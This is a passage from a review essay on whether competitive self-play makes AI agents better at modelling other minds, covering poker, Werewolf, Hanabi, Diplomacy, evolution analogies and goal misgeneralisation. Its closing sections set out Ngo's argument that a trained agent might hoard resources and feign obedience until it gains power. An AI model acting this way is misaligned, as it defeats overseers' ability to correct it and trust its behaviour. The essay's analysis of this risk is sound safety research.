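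Jiang and Wang examined 113 works from 1999 to 2026 and could classify the main evaluation in 106. Forty measured only success at a task, and 32 measured predictions from recorded actions. Nine measured a real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter had chosen, but only two of these, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots, compared the response with a forecast. A full check of the 25 works on language models found no such experiment. Jiang and Wang do not claim that language models cannot predict these responses, and their search was not exhaustive. But a good negotiating result cannot replace such an experiment, because success at a task and accuracy of prediction can move in opposite directions. In the tutoring study, predictions on new data improved while the teaching policy selected using them did worse.

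### Poker agents that keep notes

*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) looked for opponent modelling in a richer game. Three copies of Claude Sonnet played Texas Hold'em against one another for 100 hands a session. Lin and Hou varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy. They ran each of the four combinations five times, which gave 20 sessions and about 6,000 observations of one agent playing one hand.

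The notes were scored from 0 to 5. Level 0 notes contain nothing about any particular opponent, level 2 notes describe a trait, such as "aggressive player", and level 3 notes contain a conditional prediction, such as what an opponent probably holds when he checks after betting. Level 5 notes have at least the form of second-order theory of mind, because in them the agent considers what the opponent thinks of it, for example that he sees it as cautious and will therefore believe its bluffs.

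Agents with a memory file usually described opponents' traits within the first seven hands and made conditional predictions by hands 8 to 15. The average highest level was 3.0 in sessions with strategy advice and 2.8 without it, although Lin and Hou also describe individual agents reaching level 5. The level was zero in all ten sessions without memory. The difference between sessions with and without memory had a p-value of 0.008, the lowest possible in a two-sided comparison of five sessions with five. Bluffs based on a prediction about the opponent appeared in 18.2% of hands with memory and advice, 11.6% with memory alone, and none without memory, while ordinary bluffs appeared in every condition.

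The contrast is much less informative than it looks, because Lin and Hou measured the level from the memory files and had forbidden the memoryless agents to create any. A memoryless agent that modelled its opponents silently would also have scored zero. Lin and Hou acknowledge that they invited one group to write and prohibited the other from doing so, and they suggest adding agents that reflect on their opponents without saving the result. They also describe the modelling as unprompted, but the agents without strategy advice were still told to play poker and track opponents.

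The accuracy of the notes matters more, but the evidence for it is weak. Of 56 descriptions of opponents, 55% pointed in the right direction, which is not significantly better than chance (P = 0.50). Stronger descriptions tended to be of players who differed more from the rest of the table (a correlation of 0.36, P = 0.005). After an agent first described an opponent, its play shifted about twice as much as that of memoryless agents at arbitrary points, but one of the statistical tests found no significant change (P = 0.26). Agents with memory and advice followed a standard cautious strategy for opening bets 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with advice alone. Lin and Hou interpret this as exploiting particular opponents. They may be right, but all three players in a session were set up the same way, so no agent with notes played against one without them, and the study cannot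 show that notes help an agent win.

The study shows that a language model with a place to write will produce elaborate descriptions of its opponents. The model was not trained during the sessions, so it already had this ability. Memory let it accumulate evidence about the same player, which a seeker in the hiding game also needs to do before modelling its opponent helps.

### Training language models through self-play

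Most self-play training of language models aims to improve reasoning in general. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *GAMESMITH* that one attraction of games is that the rules decide who won, so the reward needs no human judge. They build on *SPIRAL* (2025), which by their account improved a model's mathematical and general reasoning by training it against itself on three text games: noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation.

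GameSmith extends this by having a language model write new zero-sum games. Li and colleagues accepted 26 of them after automatic checks and expanded the whole collection into 336 variants. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The student model first imitates a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which has played the games against itself and written out its reasoning. The student then trains by playing against itself with reinforcement learning.

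Li and colleagues tested the trained models on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects and positions. The average score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after the imitation stage, and to 64.9 after self-play. Across four models, self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Self-play using a version of the SPIRAL method added between 0.2 and 1.9 points after the same imitation stage. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying a stronger model's reasoning.

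In a control for that first stage, the 4-billion-parameter student imitated the teacher on ordinary reasoning problems instead of games and reached 60.8, slightly below the 62.5 it reached with games. One of the other models learned more from the ordinary problems. When Li and colleagues kept the games but removed the teacher's reasoning, leaving only the moves, the average fell to 28.8, well below where the student had started. So the benefit came from the written reasoning, and games were one good way to elicit it. Training on games also improved mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the arithmetic needed to score hands in some of the games.

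None of the 13 benchmarks tests social cognition. The closest in name, Web of Lies, is a logic puzzle. Li and colleagues also did not compare self-play with reinforcement learning on solitary problems in the student's second stage of training, so the points self-play added may not depend on having an opponent.

Competition can improve a language model without requiring it to model its opponent's mind. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) had one model alternately set tasks and answer them. The task-setter received a higher reward when the answers scored badly, so it learned to set harder tasks. It had to find the answerer's weak points, but neither had to track the other's beliefs. The model trained this way beat the original in 40.6% of comparisons, about the same as a model trained on an existing collection of instructions (40.9%). The original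 would beat itself a third of the time.

### Self-play in conversation

In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model directly on social skill. They used SOTOPIA, a simulated social world where two characters with private goals hold a conversation, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over apples. The model played both characters. GPT-5 then scored each one on seven criteria, including whether it achieved its goal and how the relationship changed, and the total was the reward.

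In 100 conversations against the original model, the trained model scored moderately but consistently higher than both the original and a model trained with an earlier method that rewarded single utterances. It improved more on five measures that were not part of the reward, including empathy, persuasion and willingness to compromise. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training on competing goals can bring out collaborative behaviour. But this was a mixed-motive game in which the reward included points for the relationship and for partly achieving a goal, so a character could gain by compromising and staying on good terms.

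The scoring is a larger problem. A GPT-5 model judged both the training and the final comparison, so the student may have learned to produce whatever GPT-5 scores highly. One example of good social behaviour is an offer to have fried chicken tonight in return for a promise to visit a salad bar tomorrow. The conversation ends before then, so the model could earn the reward without having to keep the promise.

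The second game, Werewolf, has a clearer result. A few players are secretly werewolves who know one another, the rest are villagers, and everyone votes each round to eliminate somebody. Players on the winning side received a reward of 1 and the others 0, with a reduction for those eliminated early. With the trained 4-billion-parameter model, the werewolves' share of wins rose from about 55% to 72%. Werewolves that survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59% of interactions, compared with 35% for those eliminated earlier. Because this compares survivors with eliminated werewolves, it suggests that hiding their identity helps them but doesn't show how much of that behaviour training produced.

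Jiang and colleagues also did not rely on self-play alone. They first fine-tuned the model on good examples, including games played by human experts, and had GPT-5 check the quality of individual utterances. Without these measures, training failed, because a player could speak nonsense and still receive the reward whenever its side won. They tested the Werewolf model only on Werewolf and the conversation model only in SOTOPIA.

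### Rewarding the prediction itself

Rewarding a model for winning encourages it to understand its opponent only indirectly. *EpiAgent* (2026) describes a training method that also rewards it for predicting what the opponent will do. The method uses two games, bargaining and a five-round version of Kuhn poker, in which each player has a hidden style of negotiating or betting. There are three possible styles in bargaining and four in poker. Before each move, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guesses the opponent's style and uses the guess to choose its move. Training alternates between two phases. In one, the reward depends on how probable the opponent's actual next move was, given the guess, so the model can learn without being told the true style. In the other, the reward is the payoff from the game, plus a small bonus for trying varied actions.

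EpiAgent did better on average than three prompting methods and than the same base model trained by self-play for payoff alone. Some of the weaker players lost points through illegal moves, but in games without any, EpiAgent still averaged 0.092 in bargaining, compared with 0.041 for the model trained on payoff alone. A version that made guesses but received no reward for their accuracy averaged 0.204 in bargaining and 0.031 in poker as second player, compared with 0.321 and 0.091 for the full method.

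The most useful experiment replaced the finished model's guesses about its opponent with random guesses or the true answer. Playing first in the bargaining game, the model averaged 0.009 with random guesses, 0.160 with its own and 0.197 with the true answer. The order was the same in the other role and in poker, so the content of the guess affects how well the model plays. None of the game-playing agents of 2018 and 2019 was tested this way. The result is good evidence that self-play can improve an opponent model that the system actually uses.

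The EpiAgent result is weaker evidence for claim 3, because competition was not the only pressure to model other players. The designers built in a step for guessing, gave the model a short list of styles to choose from, and rewarded good predictions separately. All the players compared ran on the same base model, so EpiAgent may have learned to predict players similar to itself. The main experiments also tested only the two games.

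### An experiment that could separate the explanations

GameSmith measured general reasoning but not social skill, and the other two 2026 projects measured social skill mostly inside the environments they trained on. To tell whether a gain is in social skill, general reasoning or only the trained game, researchers would have to train copies of one model in different ways and give them all the same tests. One copy would learn a game with hidden intentions through self-play, a second would play the same game against programs that never adapt, and a third would solve solitary puzzles. All three would need the same number of training steps, similar amounts of written reasoning, and rewards that a program can check. The tests would be the game against unfamiliar opponents, reasoning problems that involve no other agent, and social tasks that none of the copies had practised.

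| Where the gain lies | Trained game, new opponents | Reasoning problems | Unfamiliar social tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game alone | Better after playing the game | No change | No change |
| General reasoning | Better | Better, also after solitary puzzles | Better, also after solitary puzzles |
| Social skill | Better, especially after self-play | Little change | Better after self-play than after the other two |

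The word game by Rocca and colleagues and the hiding game by Xie and colleagues would both serve as unfamiliar social tasks if the self-play copy had trained on something else. The hiding game is particularly suitable because the correct answer about the opponent's beliefs is known, so researchers don't need a language model as judge. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues shows why such a check is necessary. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on recorded games, a model won about 38 points a match as seeker against the simple program that reacts to the last result. But it only broke even against the 2-ToM program and lost about 9 points a match to GPT-5.4. Testing it only against the simple program would have made it seem very good at reading opponents.

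All three copies would have been pretrained on human text, so the experiment could show that self-play improves social cognition but not that self-play can create it. Testing the stronger claim would require a model pretrained on material that contains little about what people think and want, such as mathematics and computer code. That model might be too poor at conversation for SOTOPIA or Werewolf, but it could play the hiding game. If it learned to track its opponent's beliefs through self-play but not through the solitary puzzles, competition would explain the ability much better than its pretraining data would.

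## What does self-play lack that the ancestral setting had?

Self-play gives an agent opponents that improve as it does, which is the easiest part of Humphrey's account to copy. His monkeys also had mothers, allies and old enemies, and they met the same few individuals every day. If claim 3 is false, this may be because one of these other conditions kept the arms race going among our ancestors, or made it favor social understanding over some easier way to win.

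| Feature of the ancestral setting | Why it would matter to social cognition | Has anyone added it to training? |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of opponents | A habit that beats one rival fails against the next, so it helps to work out who one is facing | Yes, in AlphaStar's league and in Capture the Flag |
| Mixed motives | An animal has to find out what others want and when they will cooperate | Yes, in Diplomacy, bargaining games and SOTOPIA |
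| Kinship | Relatives share some interests, so they can afford to teach and to signal honestly | Partly: team rewards are common, but degrees of relatedness are unusual |
| Choice of partners | Companions can leave, so an animal has to judge them and consider how they judge it | Partly: Werewolf players can vote somebody out |
| Lasting reputation | A trick played today affects who will cooperate tomorrow | Mainly in small simulations; opponents in the big self-play projects were anonymous |
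| Culture across generations | Learners have to understand teachers and decide whom to copy | Partly: agents imitate human games, human text or more expert agents |
| Open-ended surroundings | New situations stop a fixed habit from replacing a model of others | Partly: random arenas and machine-written games, all with fixed rules |
| Total amount of search | Useful combinations of traits may be so rare that finding them takes a vast number of attempts | No, if estimates of evolution's computation are even roughly right |

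Of the features self-play lacks, engineers have done the most to add variety among opponents. AlphaStar's league contained hundreds of opponents with different strategies, but all were trained to win, so the league lacked the unfamiliar preferences that make modelling other agents worthwhile in Robalino and Robson's theorem.

Mixed-motive games can supply such preferences, and Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe how lasting relationships could then start an arms race. Once animals return favours, one that takes favours without returning them does well as long as nobody notices. Its partners benefit from noticing and it benefits from hiding what it does, so each step requires a better understanding of the other side. But the race depends on the animals meeting again or watching one another, as the reciprocators' success did in the simulations by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. If training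 pairs anonymous agents and reshuffles them after every game, an agent that cheats has a new victim each time. The poker agents kept notes on the same opponents for 100 hands, but they were not being trained as they played.

Self-play lacks the partial kinship of the ancestral setting. In hide-and-seek, all the hiders received the same reward, so each had as much stake in a teammate's success as in its own, as if they were clones. Their interests were directly opposed to the seekers'. Our ancestors lived among half-sisters, cousins and in-laws, whose interests partly matched theirs, and had to keep track of who was related to whom. One independent developer has built a simulated world in which agents with different genes need the same resources to survive and reproduce, and either learn to cooperate or their lineages die out. The developer aims to find the smallest changes that would let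 such agents solve problems like pollution, where each gains by fouling the air for everyone. The project tests whether kinship produces cooperation, not whether it improves the agents' models of one another.

According to Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, artificial agents readily learn to follow a more knowledgeable agent through a maze, and such strategies can carry over to new environments and unfamiliar experts. But copying only spreads what some agent already knows. It can even reduce the supply of new ideas, because imitators do better than discoverers when discovery takes a lot of effort. AlphaStar's league kept its old players as opponents for the new ones, not as teachers.

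Malthusian reinforcement learning is an attempt to supply the pressure of a growing population. Agents belong to subpopulations whose sizes rise and fall with the rewards their members earn. If gathering berries earns high rewards, for example, the gatherers multiply until berries run short, and an agent then does better by finding food that no other agent is using. This crowding pushes agents out of habits that used to be good enough. However, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that the search often fails to reach outcomes that require several agents to start cooperating at once, because competition drives it.

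### Playing only with copies

An agent that trains by self-play has played only with itself. This does little harm in a two-player zero-sum game if training reaches an equilibrium, because an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent. But in a cooperative game, it can leave the agent unable to work with anyone else.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *“Other-Play” for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating. They earn something only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two agents that train together soon settle on one of the nine, say lever 4, and earn 1 every time. Another pair may settle on lever 7. An agent from the first pair and an agent from the second would then earn nothing together. Only habit distinguishes the nine levers, so two strangers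 who choose among them will match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The tenth lever is the only one that both can single out, and it earns them 0.9. Self-play does not settle on the tenth lever, because agents that train together can earn more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

The habit of pulling lever 4 is a convention. In the card game Hanabi, conventions can carry a lot of information. Players cooperate to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on hints, which may only point out cards of a certain colour or number. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private code, in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Agents that share such codes can reach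 superhuman scores together, but a stranger who gets the same hint learns only which cards are blue.

Separate training runs produce different codes. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard and colleagues (2019) found that runs with similar final scores could learn very different conventions. For example, agents from different runs used number hints to mark cards in different positions as safe to play. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes the same result in a version of Hanabi small enough to analyse exactly. One player sees which of two hands was dealt and has to signal it with one of two actions, either of which can stand for either hand. Both codes appeared across 30 separate self-play runs, and players with different codes misunderstood each other. These agents may understand their usual partner's signals perfectly, but they have learned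 only one code and have had no reason to learn how to work out another player's.

Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called other-play, which randomly shuffles the game's arbitrary labels for each agent during training, so one player's blue may be the other's red. A code that depends on a particular colour then fails, and the agents have to find strategies that work despite the shuffling. In the lever game they choose the tenth lever. In Hanabi, they scored higher with separately trained partners than ordinary self-play agents did, and in preliminary tests they also did better with people. But the method requires researchers to know in advance which labels are arbitrary, and it prepares an agent for partners that have trained for the same problem. People often coordinate through shared associations, which the shuffling also removes.

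*The Convention Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which self-play agents also failed with human partners in Overcooked, a game about running a kitchen together. It also cites a finding that people preferred agents following written rules to agents trained by reinforcement learning, even though the two kinds scored similarly. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) warn that rigid conventions can be a safety risk where people cannot adapt to them. The paper introduces a Hanabi benchmark in which agents play with programs that imitate human players.

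Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much players rely on conventions. For each play, they calculated the exact chance of failure from the hints and the visible cards. If plays that should fail 40% of the time fail only 15% of the time, something, most likely conventions, is lowering the failure rate by 25 percentage points. They compared people with agents trained by off-belief learning. Level 1 agents learn to take hints literally, and each higher level learns to interpret the play of the level below. The gap between predicted and actual failure rates rose from 1.6 percentage points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, and was 26.2 for people.

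The level-5 agents scored higher than people, averaging 24.2 against 18.5 in the human games. But agents at no level learned to use a hint about one card to tell a partner about another, which people do well. For example, a player might point out a red 3 when the red stack has only reached 1. The partner may reason that the hint would be strange unless the red 2 were also in the hand, and play the card next to the 3. When people played a card straight after a colour hint about a different card, they beat the literal prediction by 61 points. Level-5 agents beat it by 14, and made such plays about a tenth as often.

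This result may reflect the value of culture more than a human advantage in working out why a partner did something. The human games came from a website whose players publish and teach a system of conventions, so a newcomer can learn the indirect hint from a guide without inventing it or working it out at the table. The agents had no guide and no earlier generation of players to learn from.

### Diplomacy and human data

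Diplomacy has more of the features in the table than any game discussed so far. Seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then all reveal their moves at once. Players need allies to make progress, but no rule requires them to keep their promises.

In 2021, researchers at Facebook AI trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which is zero-sum. In the seven-player game, even without negotiation, its way of playing was incompatible with that of agents that had learned from human games. Diplomacy seems to have several equilibria, as the problem of the two cafés does, and an agent that has mastered one can do badly when all the other players follow another.

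The same laboratory, by then renamed Meta AI, used human data for CICERO in 2022. The system learned from records of human games to predict how people would move. Its planning method searched for stronger moves but penalized those that strayed from what a person would probably do, and the same penalty applied when it improved through self-play. A language model wrote messages to fit the planned moves. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, CICERO scored more than twice the average of the human players and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count this as human-level performance and present CICERO as an extension of the multi-agent methods behind AlphaStar.

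It is an extension, but an awkward one for claim 3. Competition made CICERO a stronger player, but its knowledge of how people ally with and betray one another came from the human games and messages it was trained on. DORA trained through competition without that knowledge, and what it learned about its copies did not transfer.

### A genome and a network's weights

Even if engineers added every feature in the table, training would change an agent differently from how natural selection changes a species. Selection acts on genomes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to specify every connection in a brain with tens of billions of neurons and many connections for each. Instead, it encodes innate drives and rules for how neurons grow, connect and change with experience. Each brain then learns nearly everything else within one lifetime.

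Gradient descent, the standard method for training a neural network, directly adjusts the learned strengths of the network's connections, called weights. It estimates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would improve the result, then adjusts them all a little. Whatever the network learns in one game stays in its weights for the next.

The difference affects what an arms race can produce. Suppose a rival always hides food on the left. Selection won't favour a gene that encodes this habit, because the rival will soon be dead and his successor may hide food on the right. It can favour a brain that quickly learns the habits of any rival. Gradient descent, however, can store "this opponent goes left" directly in the weights and change it when the opponent changes. Self-play can therefore adapt an agent to its opponent over millions of games without producing one that can learn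 about opponents without weight updates. Engineers can restore some of the pressure by changing the opponent every game, so that the weights don't have time to adapt and the agent has to use its memory during play. EpiAgent's training, which uses hidden styles of betting and bargaining, works partly this way.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues that the difference makes evolution a poor guide to AI in general. In *My Objections to “We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he compares people and AI systems at three levels:

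| What it does | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between neurons | Weights |
| Applies it to the current situation | Activity of neurons | Activity of artificial neurons |

Selection works almost entirely on the top level, and gradient descent works on the middle one. Pope allows exceptions, such as the circuits that control the heartbeat, which the genome does specify. He uses the comparison to answer a common argument, that evolution "trained" people on the African savannah to eat nourishing food but they eat ice cream in the modern world. Pope replies that modern people never trained on the savannah. They are new learners with much the same genome, who grew up in a different world and found ice cream rewarding from the first taste. Two systems that learn from different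 data usually differ more than one system does in two situations, so the example makes trained systems look less predictable than they are.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, disputes the idea that AI abilities will suddenly jump as human abilities did. He argues that most animals learn a great deal but lose it all when they die, whereas human culture began to pass some of that learning on. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches the next generation, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. AI developers already spend most of their computing power on learning that they keep, so Pope sees no comparable waste for a new system to eliminate.

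Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees that evolution is a poor analogy, but thinks a better one raises some of the same worries. He imagines a designer called Ev who built human beings 100,000 years ago. She gave them a powerful learning method and a sensible set of innate drives, tested them in Africa, and left. On her return she would recognise the appetite for sweet food, but she would hardly have predicted video games, birth control or drugs that suppress the hunger she installed. Ev stands for the programmer and a human lifetime for a training run, so Pope's objection does not apply to her. Byrnes also accepts that programmers have a large advantage over Ev, because they can watch their systems while they run and she did not.

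Byrnes's other criticism is that Pope explains how people pass ideas on, but not how they choose between ideas or keep building on the good ones. A group of agents that exchange messages has only the first of these abilities. If the agents cannot tell good ideas from bad ones, each generation will pass on more nonsense than the last.

Others have questioned Pope's history. Young animals of many species imitate their parents, and parents shape the surroundings in which their young grow up, so some of what animals learned outlasted them even before humans evolved. Culture may have mattered because it began a new kind of evolution, in which ideas competed to spread. On this view, nobody yet knows which change set our ancestors apart, and AI systems might undergo a similar one. The objection is fair, but it weakens confident predictions from evolution that AI will undergo such a change as well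 as predictions that it won't.

AI training can involve more than one level of learning, contrary to what Pope's contrast suggests. The Capture the Flag agents were trained at two levels, with selection acting on their internal rewards. A language model can pick up an opponent's habits from the text of a game in progress, with no change to its weights. In AI as in biology, therefore, an arms race favours agents that can learn about others when it cannot build that knowledge into them directly.

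### How much search evolution did

A training run is also short compared with evolution. The Capture the Flag agents' training games add up to a little over four years of continuous play. Children begin to pass false-belief tests at roughly age four, but they start with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated what it would take to repeat that selection on computers. There are about 10¹⁹ insects alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴, and Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to cover all other animals. The next question is how much computation a neuron needs. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, and an electrically realistic one 1.2 million. More detailed models need up to 10,000 times more again,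 while models that treat groups of neurons as a unit need as little as a thousandth of the simple figure. To fit a billion years of this into one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations every second. (The cheapest neurons actually put the lower end nearer 10³⁴, but in a range this wide the discrepancy hardly matters.)

The fastest supercomputer of 2012 performed 10¹⁶ operations a second. Computers were then becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would leave them just short of the bottom of the range. But engineers would not need to copy evolution's waste. Much of natural selection had little to do with intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed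 by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. A reduction of 25 would bring even the highest estimate down to 10¹⁹ operations a second, while a reduction of 5 would leave the lowest at 10²⁶.

The evolutionary search relevant to human social cognition may have been much smaller. Before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, each with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons. By the same method, simulating two million years of their evolution in one year would take at most about 2 × 10²⁴ operations a second, using the neuron model that needs the least computation. That is five billion times less than simulating all animals over a billion years with the same model. But the simulation would have to start from something like an early human brain, and nobody knows how to program one.

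These figures also depend on the assumption that repeating the process would repeat the result. Suppose that intelligence like ours evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life. Anyone who asked how often it evolves would still live on a planet where it had. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. How far it undermines the argument from evolution depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled. One common approach, the self-indication assumption, gives more weight to hypotheses on which more observers exist, so it favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of what biologists find. Under the main alternatives, the answer depends on the evolutionary record, including cases where separate lineages evolved the same ability. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record is consistent with intelligence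 being extraordinarily hard to evolve, although it rules out many specific ways in which that could be true.

The same caution applies to Humphrey's ratchet. We know of only one lineage that evolved human social cognition, and we could not study the question if it had not.

### Easy paths and hard paths

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, built on this caveat in 2020 to argue that the environments in which AI systems train could become a bottleneck. He contrasted two hypotheses. One is that there are many easy paths to general intelligence, so many environments reward it and an ordinary training algorithm can reach it through small improvements. The other is that the paths are few and hard, so agents in most environments develop narrow skills and then stop improving unless the environment has special features that prevent this.

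Ngo took the second possibility seriously because researchers had often expected a task to require general intelligence and been wrong. The programs that succeeded at chess, Go and StarCraft could do little else. He also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as we have, without the extra weight or energy use, and letting their brains evolve for 100 million years without human interference. He expected most of them to get better at what they already do, and few to become capable of advanced mathematics. Some species are too solitary to need much communication, and others have no limbs that could handle tools. Our ancestors had large groups, cooked food, hunting parties, long childhoods, teaching, nimble fingers and versatile voices. If human intelligence needed most of these at once, it will be difficult to design an environment that has the same effect.

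The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that a lack of environments had not held researchers back. Lacking a program that applied the rules had never kept anyone from mastering Go. Researchers had left hundreds of Atari games unused because their agents still struggled with the standard set of 57. GPT-3, then the leading language model, had not got through its training text even once. Ngo replied that better environments might still speed up progress, even if existing ones remained unsolved.

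Language models have since supported Gwern on one point, by becoming far more general than any game-playing agent while learning mainly from text, without anyone recreating the ancestral setting. Learning from text also lets them skip a difficulty our ancestors faced, that speaking is of little use until others can understand, and understanding is of little use until others speak. But people wrote that text, so if the path to human intelligence was hard, language models began near the end of it, and their success does not show that there are many other ways to get there.

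The hard-paths hypothesis implies that some of the features missing from self-play may help only in combination, as learning ability and capacity did in the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose. Adding features one at a time and checking whether agents get better at modelling one another could therefore miss ones that matter. If reputation matters only to agents that can choose their partners, and choosing partners matters only when some agents have learned things worth sharing, each feature could fail its test alone even though the combination would work.

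## What goals does competitive training tend to produce?

Even if engineers found the right combination of features, their agents would have spent a very long time training to compete for something inside a simulated world, and people would then want to use them for something else. Ngo, who doubted that such worlds would be easy to design, argued in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) that the agents might acquire motivations that nobody intended, and that later training might teach them to hide these motivations without removing them.

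### Ngo's argument

Ngo imagines a virtual world in which agents compete for food because each is rewarded for gathering it. To get more, they might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate, or form coalitions. Researchers would care far more about these abilities than about the food, but would find it hard to recognise each ability and reward it directly. Ngo therefore expects them to choose a reward that matters little in itself and rely on competition to produce the abilities. His first premise is that most of the interesting behaviour in such a world is not rewarded directly.

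The second premise is that some strategies help in almost every situation the agents meet. Ngo's examples are gathering resources and building coalitions. Training reinforces these strategies throughout, whatever else changes, so an agent may come to pursue them for their own sake. Ngo calls the result a core motivation and compares it to basic human biological drives.

Ngo's third premise concerns the shorter phase of fine-tuning that follows. People did not evolve to do accountancy, but they did evolve abstract thought, long-term memory and theory of mind, so they can learn it in a few years. An agent with the right general abilities would likewise need little extra training for a real job, such as chief executive. The company wants an executive that does not hoard resources for itself, but the agent already wants to amass them. Fine-tuning could remove that motivation, or the agent could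 realise that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thinks the second outcome is more likely because it takes only one additional inference, whereas the first requires removing a motivation that training has reinforced for a very long time.

The company would see a good chief executive in both cases. If the loyal agent and the pretender do the job equally well, they earn the same reward, so the training algorithm has no basis for favouring the loyal one.

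Ngo separates his argument from Bostrom's better-known claim that almost any goal makes resources useful. More money and computers would help both a system that wants to cure a disease and one that wants to prove theorems. Bostrom's claim is about an agent that already has a goal, while Ngo's is about how training gives an agent its goals. The two claims predict different behaviour, because an agent that wants money only to cure a disease will stop collecting it when more would not help, but an agent with a core motivation to amass money will carry on. The chief executive's pretence does depend on Bostrom's kind of reasoning, because hiding a motivation from people who would remove it is useful whatever the motivation is.

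Ngo also says that a sufficiently complex environment could have the same effect on a single agent as rivals would. If so, competition influences which means are useful in almost every situation, but it is not what turns those means into goals. In a world of other agents, the useful means may include alliances and deceit.

### Does a useful strategy become a goal?

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents support the first premise, since they built shelters and moved ramps without any reward for handling objects. They don't support the second. If hundreds of millions of games had given them a lasting preference for building shelters, they should have learned the later task of building a shelter around a cylinder faster than agents without that training, but they learned it slightly more slowly.

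A single-player game gives a clearer example of an agent pursuing a means after it stopped being useful. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes that contained keys and chests. Each key opened one chest, and the agent earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it already held.

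Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea from reinforcement learning to any kind of learning, and adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes an agent that cannot find the chests. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that greater skill may not help, because a system that understands its world better can plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

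Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that accompany the reward during training and are easier to learn, for instance because feedback arrives more often. In the mazes, for example, the agent had to pick up a key before it could open a chest. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who noted that an agent with limited experience often earns more of the true reward if it trains on a substitute. The internal rewards of the Capture the Flag agents were substitutes of this kind.

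How strongly an agent pursues a substitute goal depends partly on how often that goal and the intended one require different actions during training. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent on a platform game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. But when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for the coin. A third agent, trained to search mazes for cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner, was harder to correct. When the researchers trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

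Ngo's premise is strongest for strategies that almost never fail, because training then contains few situations that would teach an agent that resources are only a means. But a rich world would probably contain many such situations, such as when another berry isn't worth the walk or a large store attracts thieves. If a few exceptions are enough, as they were in the platform game, competition among many agents might correct the tendency to value resources for their own sake, even though it is supposed to create that tendency. Nobody has measured how common the exceptions would have to be in a large multi-agent world.

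The word "goal" also has a limited meaning in these experiments. The agents were fairly simple networks that chose their moves from the picture on the screen. During training, a second component estimated how well each game was going. In the platform game, the coin had always been next to the end wall. The estimates were highest at that wall, and the coin itself made no noticeable difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, although the estimates were highest just before the wall. The component that made the estimates had learned to give the wall a high value, while the one that chose the moves had learned to go right. These agents show that a means can persist as a habit, but Ngo's chief executive would also have to represent what it wants, foresee that people would take that motivation away, and plan around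 them.

### Would later training remove the motivation?

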